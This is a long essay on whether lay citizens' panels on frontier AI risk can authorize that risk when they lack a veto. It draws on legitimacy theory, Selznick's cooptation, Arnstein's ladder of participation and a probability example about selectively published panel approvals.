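# Citizen approval of AI risk without the power to refuse

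## Lay panels on frontier AI and the argument against approval without a veto

A lay panel is a group of ordinary citizens who meet to learn about a question, discuss it and give a judgment. Ireland has used such panels on constitutional questions, and France used one on climate policy. Since 2023, several political theorists and campaigners have wanted one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A panel might say what these systems should never do, how fast companies should develop them, or how much risk the public will tolerate. It is much less clear what would happen if the panel said no. In two of the recent proposals, AI companies could proceed anyway. One objection is that a panel that cannot stop anything might still leave people believing that the public had agreed to the risk.

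### How a panel works

Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are the best-known kinds of lay panel. More than 1,000 have now run worldwide, according to *New Paper*, DemocracyNext's announcement of a study of AI's uses in such panels. Members are chosen by lottery, a method called sortition. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and the method's best-known advocate, describes the principle in *What If We Fired All the Politicians?* as "one person, one lottery ticket". She values sortition because it brings in people who would never stand for election.

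Organisers usually select a panel in two steps. They invite a large random sample, and from those who reply they pick a group that matches the population, because people who accept an invitation tend to differ from those who ignore it. Taiwan did this in 2024 to get advice on fraudulent online advertisements made with generative AI. According to Audrey Tang, the country's first minister of digital affairs, the government texted 200,000 random numbers and ended up with 447 people who statistically resembled the country. A panel typically meets over a few weekends, sometimes for months. Organisers pay the members and bring in experts and facilitators. The panel then gives its judgment to the convenor, meaning the company, government or other body that set it up.

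A panel's own rules of discussion might also leave it unable to refuse, whatever the convenor would do with a refusal. In Taiwan the members sat at online tables of ten, and a proposal went forward only if everyone at the table could live with it. Tang calls this "Consent, if not consensus", and notes that the most drastic proposals never get through. The rule is a sensible way to find common ground on scam advertisements, but on frontier AI it could keep a demand to halt development off the final list even if most members favoured it.

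### Why anyone would ask one about frontier AI

In five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each pollster worded the question differently (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). But polls give only broad indicators of how people would judge particular proposals, as Kevin Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Panel members have several days to consider an issue, rather than the few seconds a poll respondent has, and can question an expert.

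Alice Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, objects that small groups inside the companies settle the rules for AI behaviour behind closed doors. Some of these decisions are about values. An engineer may be able to estimate the chance that a system escapes human control, but has no special standing to decide whether people should run that chance for the sake of better medicine or faster growth. A forum post of August 2026, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests tasks that fit this division of labour. An assembly could set limits in advance on how officials respond to an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

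Kris Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, gives a more practical reason for public input. Rose, a policy fellow at Georgetown who also works on AI at IBM, sees the public as anxious about the technology and distrustful of both the federal government and technology executives. He thinks public input could bring AI into line with what society expects, calm the anxiety, increase adoption, and help companies and governments regain legitimacy. These aims can be legitimate, since a technology that people had really shaped might deserve more trust. But a company could want a panel to calm the public and attract customers even if the panel changed nothing.

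### What the proposed panels could refuse

Before the current alarm, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) recommended choosing citizens by lot to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argued for a worldwide assembly to counter competition between states. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, now works to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Its stated goals concern dialogue, better-informed local decisions and shared learning, but do not include a power to refuse.

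The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) explains why this agreement might change little. The companies fear one another, as do the US and Chinese governments. The paper likens the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and a hunter who stops trusting the others settles for a hare. Here the stag is a frontier that moves slowly enough for people to make it safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. On this view, nobody has to force the players to slow down if they are assured that the others are doing the same. That assurance takes verification and a witness whom every party believes. Outside evaluators could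 do the verifying, but if the labs hire them and define the risk thresholds, a rival has little reason to feel reassured. This is the appeal of a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and national governments.

This argument is about trust, and it does not show that an assembly should have a veto. A witness can report that a company has exceeded the agreed pace without being able to stop the company. An assembly that set the pace, as in the paper's title, would do more than witness, and the force of its refusal would depend on who had agreed to obey it.

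A month earlier Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had laid out a much fuller plan for a "global constitution" for AI, in three tiers:

- In the first, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what the technology should do and what it should never do. A draft could be ready within months.
- In the second, people would deliberate with each other online in real time, with AI systems as facilitators, and would test and correct the draft.
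- In the third, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The citizens in the final assembly could therefore formally reject everything put to them, but they could not compel a company to comply. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She expects pressure to come from reputation and from excluding defectors from joint safety research and preferential access to chips and computing power. She concedes that many of the declaration's signatories violate it daily.

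*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) relies on a financial incentive instead. It concerns model constitutions, documents in which companies set out the values and directives that should guide their models' behaviour. After three months of briefing, a council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years and choose three constitutions from a pool of submissions. Frontier labs and research organisations could submit constitutions, and so could members of the public if their submission had 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check the submissions for missing components and undue risks. A company that wanted federal contracts would then have to train its models to follow one of the three chosen constitutions.

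This council has some leverage, because the backers of a constitution it passed over would lose federal business. But Frazier gives it the task of selecting three constitutions from the pool and describes no option of selecting none. Later councils could keep, amend or replace what they inherited, which again assumes that some constitution is in force. A company could forgo the contracts and train its models as it liked, although Frazier expects few would. However, he does not ask the council to approve any level of catastrophic risk. It would choose how a model should behave and would never consider whether anyone should build it.

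The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, starts from the opposite default. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Under such a ban, the public could block development by saying nothing. But the letter has no legal force, and it doesn't specify who could give the buy-in. A lay panel, a referendum or even an opinion poll might do it.

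| Proposal | What citizens would do | What would follow from a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landemore and Tang, assembly on the pace of frontier AI | Help companies and states trust a common pace | Depends on who has undertaken to obey; the case rests on assurance, not coercion |
| Landemore, three-tier consultation | Write and revise a global AI constitution | Loss of reputation and perhaps of cooperation; nothing a court could enforce |
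| Frazier, constitution council | Select three model constitutions from a pool | No federal contracts for models trained to other constitutions; no stated option to refuse them all |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Give or withhold "strong public buy-in" | The ban stays, if a government has enacted one |

AI companies have also run their own public consultations. In a Brussels address summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz described the efforts of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as useful building blocks with serious limits. The labs control the agenda, so key questions are often excluded, and the public's input is advisory. Some of the exercises were online only, drew on narrow samples, or screened out people who knew nothing about AI. She asked whether processes "commissioned by the very organisations they're meant to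 govern" can ever amount to "genuine democratic oversight", or whether they are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking".

A company could want credit for consulting people and also intend to abide by their decision. Observers could tell whether it had that intention only by seeing how it responded to a decision it disliked, which they can't do when the panel approves.

### The terms

The objection depends on distinguishing approval, consent and authorization, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Approval* is a panel's statement that a project or a level of risk is acceptable, whatever power the panel has. *Consent* is an act by which people make permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. A patient's agreement, for example, makes surgery permissible when the same cut without it would be an assault. Tang uses the word more loosely, for a proposal that a table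 can live with. A panel can approve of something to which nobody has consented. *Authorization* here means any act that gives someone a right to proceed that they would otherwise lack. Consent is one such act, and a legislature's vote may be another.

A *veto* is a power to refuse that stops the project unless the holder changes its mind. A veto is *overridable* if another body can set the refusal aside by a stated procedure. A decision has *legitimacy* when someone rightfully made or imposed it, and *perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that it does. *Legitimation* is activity that produces this belief, whether or not the decision is legitimate. Frazier warns of something close to this, which he calls "participation washing". The older idea behind his warning is what the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein called *tokenism*, participation that gives people a hearing but no power over the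 result.

### The argument

In these terms the objection runs as follows.

1. Imposing a catastrophic risk on people requires their authorization.
2. A panel's approval gives that authorization only if the panel's refusal would have had effect.
3. The panels on offer lack the power to make a refusal effective.
4. Companies, governments and much of the public would treat the approval as authorization all the same.

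So the approval of such a panel would make the imposition look justified without making it so.

The first three premises show only that the panel has not authorized anything, and someone else may have. If an elected legislature had already validly permitted a company to proceed, the panel's approval would be superfluous and not much of a deception. The argument is strongest where no such permission exists and the panel's approval is used in its place.

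Premise 1 has an intuitive appeal that shows in how people inside the industry talk. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The complaint is partly about the odds and partly about whose lives are at risk, and better odds would not answer the second part. The obvious objection is that societies routinely impose risks on people without asking them, from aircraft overhead to chemical plants upwind. A defender of the premise can reply that elected governments limit those risks, and that voters survive most failures and can demand changes. Perhaps neither is true of a catastrophe from frontier AI, particularly while a handful of companies and two governments set nearly all the terms, as the campaigners writing in Eunews object.

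The word "their" raises a harder problem. If every person at risk must agree, a single holdout blocks everything, and giving a panel a veto would not help. The premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about collective authorization, but that requires a contested account of how a few hundred people chosen by lottery can act for everyone else. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book in *The Nation*, accuses her of trying to rescue democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it". Premise 2 survives this dispute because it states only a necessary condition. Someone can accept that a panel needs a veto to authorize anything and still doubt that having one lets it authorize much.

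The argument depends on what counts as an "effect" in premise 2. If any influence counts, premise 3 looks weak, because a refusal under Landemore's scheme would do reputational damage and a refusal by Frazier's council would do commercial damage. If only a veto counts, premise 3 holds for both, but premise 2 becomes more demanding and needs a better defence than intuition. That defence would have to explain why a refusal that damages a project without stopping it should count for nothing. Anyone who uses the argument has to keep to one reading in both premises.

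A convenor's promises could also change the answer to premise 3. Landemore asks governments to commit to acting on the results, and a credible commitment could give a panel a power that its founding document left out. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam make the same point from experience with online participation. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, they warn that digital platforms can produce engagement without real influence unless institutions support them.

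Premise 4 is a prediction about how people will react, and the way advocates describe the benefits of public input gives it some support. Rose offers public input as a way to rebuild legitimacy. Landemore, urging Anthropic to consult the public, assumes that public input confers legitimacy and adds that it can also improve a model. The August forum post describes an assembly that would help set the limits within which officials are "authorized" to act in an emergency. None of these writers is trying to mislead anyone. Landemore says that a text drawn from chatbot users would have only limited legitimacy, but a company citing the text later would have less reason to repeat that caveat.

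The prediction could be wrong. Rose acknowledges that Americans have little trust in technology executives or the federal government, and people who distrust a convenor may discount any panel it funds. They may also notice if stopping was never on the agenda. If so, the approval would reassure nobody, and the only remaining objection to the panel would be that it wasted its members' time.

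## Approval as evidence, as authorization and as reassurance

A panel's approval can reassure people, provide evidence that citizens who understood a project would accept it, and authorize the project. In ordinary politics, one decision often does all three. When a town votes for a bypass, the vote shows what residents want and permits the council to build it, and most people stop wondering whether the council has the right to.

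Approval can easily serve as evidence, authorization or reassurance without serving as all three. Suppose a hospital asks 200 former patients whether they would have the same operation again, and 190 say yes. That is good evidence that the next patient would agree to it, but the surgeon still has to ask her. If the hospital puts the result on a poster in the waiting room, the poster may calm her, and it would calm her just as well if the hospital had made the number up. A patient who understands the operation and agrees to it only to please her daughter has authorized it, but her agreement is little evidence of what other patients would choose.

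The confusion is harder to avoid with a lay panel, because the sentence "the panel found the risk acceptable" can be used as evidence, authorization or reassurance. The argument against panels without a veto concerns authorization (premise 2) and reassurance (premise 4) but leaves out evidence, and this omission gives defenders of advisory panels their best reply.

### Legitimacy as rightfulness and as belief

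The difference between authorization and reassurance matches an old disagreement over the word "legitimate". Political philosophers call power legitimate when it is morally justified, whatever the people under it think. The German sociologist Max Weber instead called power legitimate when the people involved in it believe that it is. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, explains why most social scientists followed Weber. A scholar who thinks all religious belief is unfounded may still want to understand Ayatollah Khomeini's legitimacy in Iran, and the scholar's own view of religion doesn't help with that.

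Beetham nevertheless calls Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only belief, anyone who can produce the belief can produce the legitimacy. The political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset came close to saying this when he defined a system's legitimacy as its capacity to create and maintain the belief that its institutions suit the society. Beetham objects that, taken to its conclusion, this would mean the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of poor public relations, not because anything was wrong with how they ruled. A company that convened a panel could reason the same way and conclude that it needed nothing more once enough people believed the public had agreed.

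Weber's defenders can answer that people usually think a government legitimate for reasons that refer to what it is actually like. Beetham has some sympathy with this, but he thinks power can lose its justification before anyone notices. His example is the British electoral system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins the seat. Britons went on believing that elections should represent them, while the results diverged further and further from their votes. On Beetham's account, the system's legitimacy was weakening before people publicly acknowledged it.

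By his own definition, power is legitimate to the extent that it conforms to established rules, that beliefs shared by the powerful and their subordinates can justify those rules, and that the subordinates have shown consent through their actions. An investigator who applies this definition judges power by the society's own standard, not by what any rational person would have to accept or by a poll on whether people feel that the power is legitimate.

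People can be mistaken about whether a panel's approval is legitimate, even by their own standards. Suppose most people think a public decision about AI counts only if it could have gone either way. If the company would have launched whatever the panel said, the panel's approval fails that standard, even for people who currently find it reassuring. They would lose confidence if they learned the facts, without changing their values.

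The third part of Beetham's definition is the most relevant to a panel's approval. He argues that acts such as voting, swearing allegiance or signing an agreement help to make power legitimate, and that this is different from reporting a belief in its legitimacy. People may perform these acts purely out of self-interest and still be bound by them. The acts also create obligations for the powerful, so a company that promises nothing in return for a panel's approval takes the benefit without accepting the obligations. The powerful can also use the acts to confirm their position to third parties who took no part, which is roughly how the approval of a few hundred people could come to matter to millions.

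Whether a panel's approval counts as consent on behalf of other citizens depends on a society's conventions. Beetham notes that in earlier societies some men could consent on behalf of their wives, tenants and even descendants. More individualist cultures reject this unless the person consenting is explicitly acting as a representative. There is not yet a settled convention that people chosen by lot are representatives in this sense, though advocates of lay panels may hope to establish one.

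*Energy policy by beauty contests*, a study that uses Beetham's scheme to examine regional sustainability policy, lists the withdrawal of consent as the failure that corresponds to this third part. Voters can withdraw their consent at the next election, but a panel that met for four weekends will have dissolved by the time a risk turns out to be larger than its briefing suggested, and the company can go on citing its approval.

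### Sharing responsibility without sharing power

Organisations used public participation to secure their own position long before anyone proposed a panel on AI. The American sociologist Philip Selznick described one case in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and supplied electricity and fertilizer in a poor farming region, promised to work through the region's own people and institutions. Selznick called what followed *cooptation*. In the definition quoted by Betz (1964) in *Philip Selznick*, an organisation coopts outsiders when it absorbs them into its leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence".

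Selznick distinguished two kinds of cooptation. In informal cooptation, the agency gave real influence to groups strong enough to obstruct it. The region's agricultural colleges and their allies among organised farmers gained a large say over its farm programme this way, without much publicity. In formal cooptation, the agency gave ordinary farmers, who had less power, an official place in local associations that helped carry out its programmes. These farmers shared responsibility for the exercise of power, but the agency and its stronger partners kept the power. In return, the agency gained an organised way to reach farmers and a claim to local support.

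A panel without a veto looks a lot like formal cooptation. Its members have a visible role in a decision and their names may appear on the report, while the company keeps control of what happens next. Selznick's distinction between formal and informal cooptation also suggests looking for real influence outside the panel, among organisations such as chip suppliers or defence ministries that could slow the company down without a seat on it.

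The definition, however, requires neither deceit nor a bad result. Betz read Selznick as showing that cooptation could keep an organisation stable and channel popular feeling into the democratic development of a region. The TVA's history is also disputed. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis that examines Selznick's book, emphasises political conflict, policy networks and "ruthless domination" in the agency's early development. The TVA case is better evidence that participation can work this way than that it usually does.

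The political scientist Murray Edelman (1975) argues in *The Language of Participation and the Language of Resistance* that officials can present their dealings with a weak group as either joint decision-making or a conflict of interests. If people accept the first description, the group becomes less inclined to resist, and outsiders become less likely to think the group is treated unfairly. He compares most formal policy discussion to a rain dance, because it is presented as a way to change events but changes what people believe.

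Edelman's examples include the German codetermination laws, which gave workers formal representation in the management of their plants. In his telling, the laws mostly made the workers' representatives sensitive to the managers' financial problems, though many people had expected a radical measure.

But the representatives may have learned something true about the firm's finances and sensibly changed their minds. The same doubt would apply to a lay panel that spent several days with a company's engineers and then supported its plans. An outsider could not easily tell whether the panel had learned from the company or been won over by it. It would help to know whether a second panel, briefed mainly by the company's critics, had reached the same verdict.

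Edelman's case is weaker than his rain dance comparison suggests. Some of his examples are compulsory meetings in prisons and mental hospitals, which are very different from a panel of paid volunteers. Experiments on perceived fairness test more directly whether having a say without any power reassures people. Edelman also admits that calling a procedure ritualistic is partly a value judgement, because it means treating the small changes the procedure produces as unimportant. And he allows that, where discontent is widespread, the authorities learn from political discussion how much people will tolerate before disorder becomes likely. So even exercises he regards as mostly ritual can supply evidence.

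### Who takes the blame

Shared responsibility matters most when something goes wrong. If a company releases an AI system after a panel has approved the risk, and the system later contributes to a serious accident, the company can say that it consulted ordinary citizens, briefed them at length and won their agreement. Critics who had demanded public involvement will find this awkward to answer. Some of the blame then moves to the panel's 100 members, who could not have stopped the release or attached conditions to it.

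The members may deserve criticism if they gave careless advice, but it is hard to see how they could deserve it for the release itself if the company would have gone ahead whatever they said. They are also badly placed to defend themselves, because they have gone back to their jobs, have no press office, and may never have seen the company's internal test results.

Consulting a panel could also increase the blame a company receives, if the panel's report recorded doubts that the company then ignored. A refusal would be riskier still, because a company that proceeded anyway would probably attract more anger after an accident than one that had never asked. A company that wants protection from blame therefore has a reason to hold a panel only when it expects approval, and to keep quiet about any refusal. Both practices make an approval weaker evidence.

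### How much one published yes is worth

Suppose a company wants to use a panel of 100 people to show that citizens at large would accept a certain risk from a new AI system if they understood it. If informed citizens would accept the risk, the panel says yes with probability 0.8. If they would not, the panel still says yes with probability 0.2, because a group of 100 can be unrepresentative or be misled by one persuasive speaker. Before the panel meets, an observer thinks the two possibilities are equally likely.

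A panel is then four times as likely to say yes if informed citizens would accept the risk as if they would refuse it. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, and an observer multiplies their starting odds by it to get the new odds. Even odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. For example, if informed citizens would accept 500 of 1,000 projects and refuse the other 500, panels approve 400 of the first group and 100 of the second, so 400 of the 500 approvals, or 80%, are correct.

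If the company can run up to three independent panels and publishes only the first yes, it has nothing to publish only when all three refuse. When informed citizens would accept the risk, the probability of three refusals is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the company gets a yes 99.2% of the time. When they would not, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so it gets a yes 48.8% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a published yes falls from 4 to 0.992 / 0.488, or about 2, and the probability that informed citizens would accept the risk falls to about 67%. Of the 1,000 projects, 244 now have a published approval for a risk that informed citizens would refuse, up from 100.

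| What the company does | Chance of a favourable report if citizens would accept | Chance if they would not | Probability of acceptance, given the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs one panel and publishes the result either way | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Runs up to three panels and publishes only the first yes | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67% |
| Runs up to ten panels and publishes only the first yes | almost 100% | 89% | 53% |
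| Issues a favourable report whatever the panels say | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the report has no value as evidence and leaves the observer at even odds. It could still be effective as reassurance.

All of these figures assume that the observer knows what the company is doing. An observer who sees a single yes and thinks only one panel was held will still put the probability that citizens accept the risk at 80%. The error is largest when the yes came from the third panel, because an observer who also saw the two earlier refusals would put the probability at 20%.

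Real panels would not be fully independent, since a company might give them all the same briefing and facilitators. If this made every panel return the same answer, the company would gain nothing by repeating the exercise, and the likelihood ratio would stay at 4. But a slanted briefing can weaken the evidence even if the company runs only one panel and publishes the result honestly. Suppose the briefing raises the chance of a mistaken yes from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves the chance of a correct yes at 0.8. The probability of acceptance after a yes is then only 57%. Outsiders therefore need to see the briefing and the exact question as well as the verdicts.

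These calculations don't depend on how the company would respond to a refusal. As long as the two probabilities stay the same, a yes is equally good evidence whether or not the panel has a veto. But a veto might change the probabilities. Members might study harder if they knew their answer would be final, but a company would also have more to gain from lobbying them, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

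### The defence of advisory panels

The strongest reply open to defenders of advisory panels is therefore to give up the claim that a panel authorizes anything and recommend it as a source of evidence. People accept opinion polls as evidence even though polls have no veto. A legislature deciding how much risk to allow would want to know what people think after several days of study, and a panel can help it find out, even if the legislature remains free to disagree with the panel. Premise 2 is no objection to such a panel, because it sets a condition on authorizing, which the panel does not claim to do.

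A convenor who treats approval as evidence has to publish refusals as readily as approvals. It would help to announce each panel before it meets, so that outsiders can count the panels and ask about any whose results were never published. The convenor also has to describe the result accurately. "A panel of 100 people found this risk acceptable" reports evidence, whereas "the public has approved this risk" claims much more. If companies and officials start making the second claim instead of the first, premise 4 is true of them and the original worry returns, however well they ran the panel.

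Stronger evidence of approval would still not amount to permission. In the invented example, three independent approvals, with no refusals left out, would raise the probability that informed citizens would accept the risk to about 98%, but nobody has asked most of them. The surgeon with 190 satisfied patients out of 200 likewise has evidence rather than permission. If premise 1 is correct and no legislature has authorized the project, the company has good evidence but no permission. Whether giving the panel a veto would provide that permission depends on what consent requires.

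## Arnstein's ladder and the power given to public panels on AI

A convenor can give a panel many powers short of a veto. It can let the panel choose its own experts, promise a public reply to every recommendation, or give members seats on the committee that makes the decision. The best-known scale for comparing such powers comes from American cities in the 1960s, where officials had to involve poor residents in planning their neighbourhoods but often didn't let them decide anything.

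### The eight rungs

Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, published in a planning journal in July 1969, draws on three federal programmes. Urban renewal cleared and rebuilt run-down districts. The anti-poverty programme funded about 1,000 local Community Action Programs and called for the "maximum feasible participation" of the people they served. Model Cities, run by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), offered some 150 cities money for comprehensive plans to improve poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, which she criticised in the paper.

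Arnstein defines citizen participation as citizen power. People excluded from politics and the economy must gain a share in deciding the goals, how to spend taxes and who gets contracts. Without this shift in power, she argues, participation lets officials claim that they considered every side while only some sides benefit. Her ladder ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result.

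| Rung | What happens | One of her examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8. Citizen control | Residents govern a programme and negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change it | A neighbourhood corporation in Cleveland with a $1.8 million federal grant |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents have the dominant say over a plan | New Haven residents with 11 of 21 board seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant |
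| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | Philadelphia residents with five of 11 committee seats and a veto |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise, and officials keep the right to decide | A few hand-picked poor people on a board where the others can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and guarantee nothing about using them | Attitude surveys and public hearings |
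| 3. Informing | Officials explain their plans and offer no channel for a reply | A Providence official defending, in technical language, a plan to put four of six playgrounds in the white half of a mixed area |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the residents' attitudes as the problem | Tenant groups steered towards clean-up campaigns and away from evictions |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a committee to "educate" residents or to engineer their support | Urban renewal committees that served mostly as letterheads |

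Arnstein calls rungs 1 and 2 non-participation, rungs 3 to 5 tokenism, and rungs 6 to 8 citizen power. She says she designed the scheme to be provocative, and that the real world might have 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries. Her examples illustrate the rungs but cannot show how common each one was. She does estimate that only about 15 of the first 75 cities in the Model Cities program shared power with residents to any significant degree, and that all but one of those 15 did so because angry residents demanded it.

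### Approval on the lower rungs, and a veto in Philadelphia

Approval without a veto can fall on different rungs of the ladder, depending on what officials want from a committee and what they do with its answer. The urban renewal committees were at the bottom even though their members could say yes or no. Federal guidelines described the committees' work as public relations, support and gathering information. An AI company that convened a panel to announce the panel's approval would be on the same rung. A company that wanted to know the panel's opinion but guaranteed nothing would be consulting. It would be placation if the panel went on to advise on the details over many months while the company judged which advice was feasible.

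One of Arnstein's stories shows that approval on the bottom rung can be sincere. Residents at a neighbourhood meeting sign a proposal for a centre that will bring doctors, welfare workers and employment specialists under one roof, and they proudly tell their neighbours about it. The centre costs $2 million a year but only refers people to the same waiting lines at the same agencies across town, which now turn away anyone without a referral slip. The residents hadn't asked the important questions and had no advisers of their own to read the small print.

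Her article also contains evidence in favour of advisory panels. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed lessons in how to be better consumers. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which hardly anyone else nearby would do. Planners and residents agreed to drop the lessons and set up credit institutions instead. The residents did not need a veto, because the planners had been mistaken about a fact and had no strong reason to resist correction. An AI company that learned from a panel that its product confused elderly users would probably respond in the same way. It would have much more reason to resist a panel that told it not to build the product.

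The choice of questions can determine much of a consultation's result before anyone answers. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods repeatedly found that mothers most wanted small playgrounds, and Arnstein suspects they asked for something small because they thought they might get it. Had they known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. At a meeting in New Haven, officials responded to a hostile crowd of 300 by asking for a show of hands on each part of their plan, starting with those in favour of a health clinic. A panel on frontier AI could face the same problem if its convenor asked which safeguards it preferred and left out the option of waiting.

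Residents in Philadelphia obtained a veto by withholding their approval. The city had written a Model Cities application of more than 400 pages and called a hasty meeting to ask community leaders to endorse it. They objected that nobody had consulted them, and one threatened to organise a neighbourhood protest against it. The city gave them a couple of weeks, and they returned with a new section on participation, which the city sent to HUD word for word. Under it, a federation of neighbourhood groups called the Area Wide Council gained its five seats and more than $20,000 a month for staff and expenses. The city's planners could not submit a plan to the city council until they had settled any differences with the federation.

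Arnstein puts this arrangement on rung 6. On rung 7 she describes a similar one for residents too embittered to sit on a joint board, who form a separate group and can veto a plan if negotiation fails. The veto did not give residents full control in either case, because federal law also let the city council reject any plan. A company with an advisory panel is in a much stronger position than that council was, because it can go ahead after the panel has refused.

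Arnstein thought partnership worked best when citizen leaders answered to an organised community and could pay themselves and hire and fire their own technical staff. Philadelphia's federation thought its support was strong enough to bargain with the city council over last-minute objections. A panel chosen by lottery could have the money and staff but has no organised community behind it. Its members answer to nobody, which protects them from lobbying by supporters but leaves them with few allies if the convenor ignores them.

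### What a single scale leaves out

Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks planners should stop using the ladder. In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006), he objects that it combines a measure of how much influence people have with an assumption that more influence is better. He replaces it with a "democracy cube" with three dimensions: who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority their conclusions have.

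The cube separates exercises that the ladder lumps together. On the ladder, an open website that attracts 5,000 AI enthusiasts and a panel of 100 randomly chosen people who study for four weekends are both consultation if the company promises nothing, but the panel would give much better evidence of what informed citizens think. The ladder also shows little about which questions people have power over. A panel with complete control over a very small matter, such as how politely a company's chatbot declines a request, would have citizen control even if the company kept every decision about whether to train a more dangerous system.

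But Fung keeps authority as one of his dimensions, so his cube adds to the ladder more than it refutes it. Making a panel perfectly representative does not give it power over the result. Arnstein's question about power is still the right one to start with when asking whether a panel can authorize a risk, though the answer also depends on who took part.

Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum make a different criticism in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement* (2006), a paper on health services. They argue that Arnstein looks only at power, and so ignores the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals have, and the fact that some patients value taking part for its own sake. A patient may know better than any doctor what a treatment is like to live with, and still not want to run the ward. Pushing everyone towards the top rung could then make a service worse.

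This is a good objection to citizen control of AI development. Few people would want a randomly chosen group to design the tests for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. It is a weaker objection to a veto, because judging whether a measured risk is acceptable takes less technical skill than measuring it. A veto can still do harm if the panel misunderstands the measurements or blocks a system that would have saved lives. Arnstein herself lists several arguments against community control, including expense, inefficiency, opportunistic leaders and conflict with professional standards, and says that nobody should take them lightly.

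Carole Pateman's *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) draws a simpler set of distinctions for participation in workplaces. In *pseudo* participation, managers have already decided and use discussion to persuade workers to accept the decision. In *partial* participation, workers can influence the decision, but managers keep the final power to make it. In *full* participation, every member of the deciding body has equal power over the outcome.

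In Pateman's scheme, the type of participation depends partly on when a consultation happens, which is easy to overlook on Arnstein's ladder. Two advisory panels could have identical members, budgets and formal powers, but if the company has already committed itself to a launch when one of them meets, that panel is taking part in pseudo participation, while the other may have real influence. Her scheme has no obvious place for a panel whose only power is a veto. The company would decide what to build and the panel would decide whether it could go ahead, which gives the panel more than influence but well short of equal power over the whole decision.

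### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) adapts this tradition to AI companies and regulators. Its Democracy Levels draw on Arnstein and on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, which describes how much of the driving has passed from the human to the machine. The levels describe how much of a decision has passed from an authority that can act alone, such as a company, to a democratic process. In most of the paper's examples, that process is a representative group of people who deliberate.

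| Level | Who decides | How a company would get rules on persuasion by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | The company alone | It writes the rules |
| L1 | The company, after a public process that it chose to start and whose question it set | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| L2 | The public process, unless the company amends or vetoes the result by a procedure or criteria laid down beforehand | The public writes the rules, and they apply unless the company uses that procedure |
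| L3 | The public process, with no company veto | The rules apply as written unless an agreed procedure finds them infeasible |
| L4 | As at L3, but an agreed condition starts the process automatically | A binding process begins whenever the company is about to deploy a new model |
| L5 | A system of public bodies that also decides when and how to hold such processes | The public bodies control what sets off a revision of the rules |

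One company can be at different levels for different decisions. In a hypothetical example, Ovadya and colleagues put a company's decisions about whether to release a new model at L2 and its decisions about the text that guides the model's behaviour at L4.

At L2, the company holds the veto. If a panel decides that a company should not release a model, the refusal takes effect by default, but the company can veto it and release the model. The panel therefore has a veto that the company can override. How much power this gives the panel depends on the override procedure. If the chief executive only has to disagree, L2 is barely different from L1. If the company must get an independent board to agree and must publish its reasons before the release, overriding the panel becomes slower and more embarrassing.

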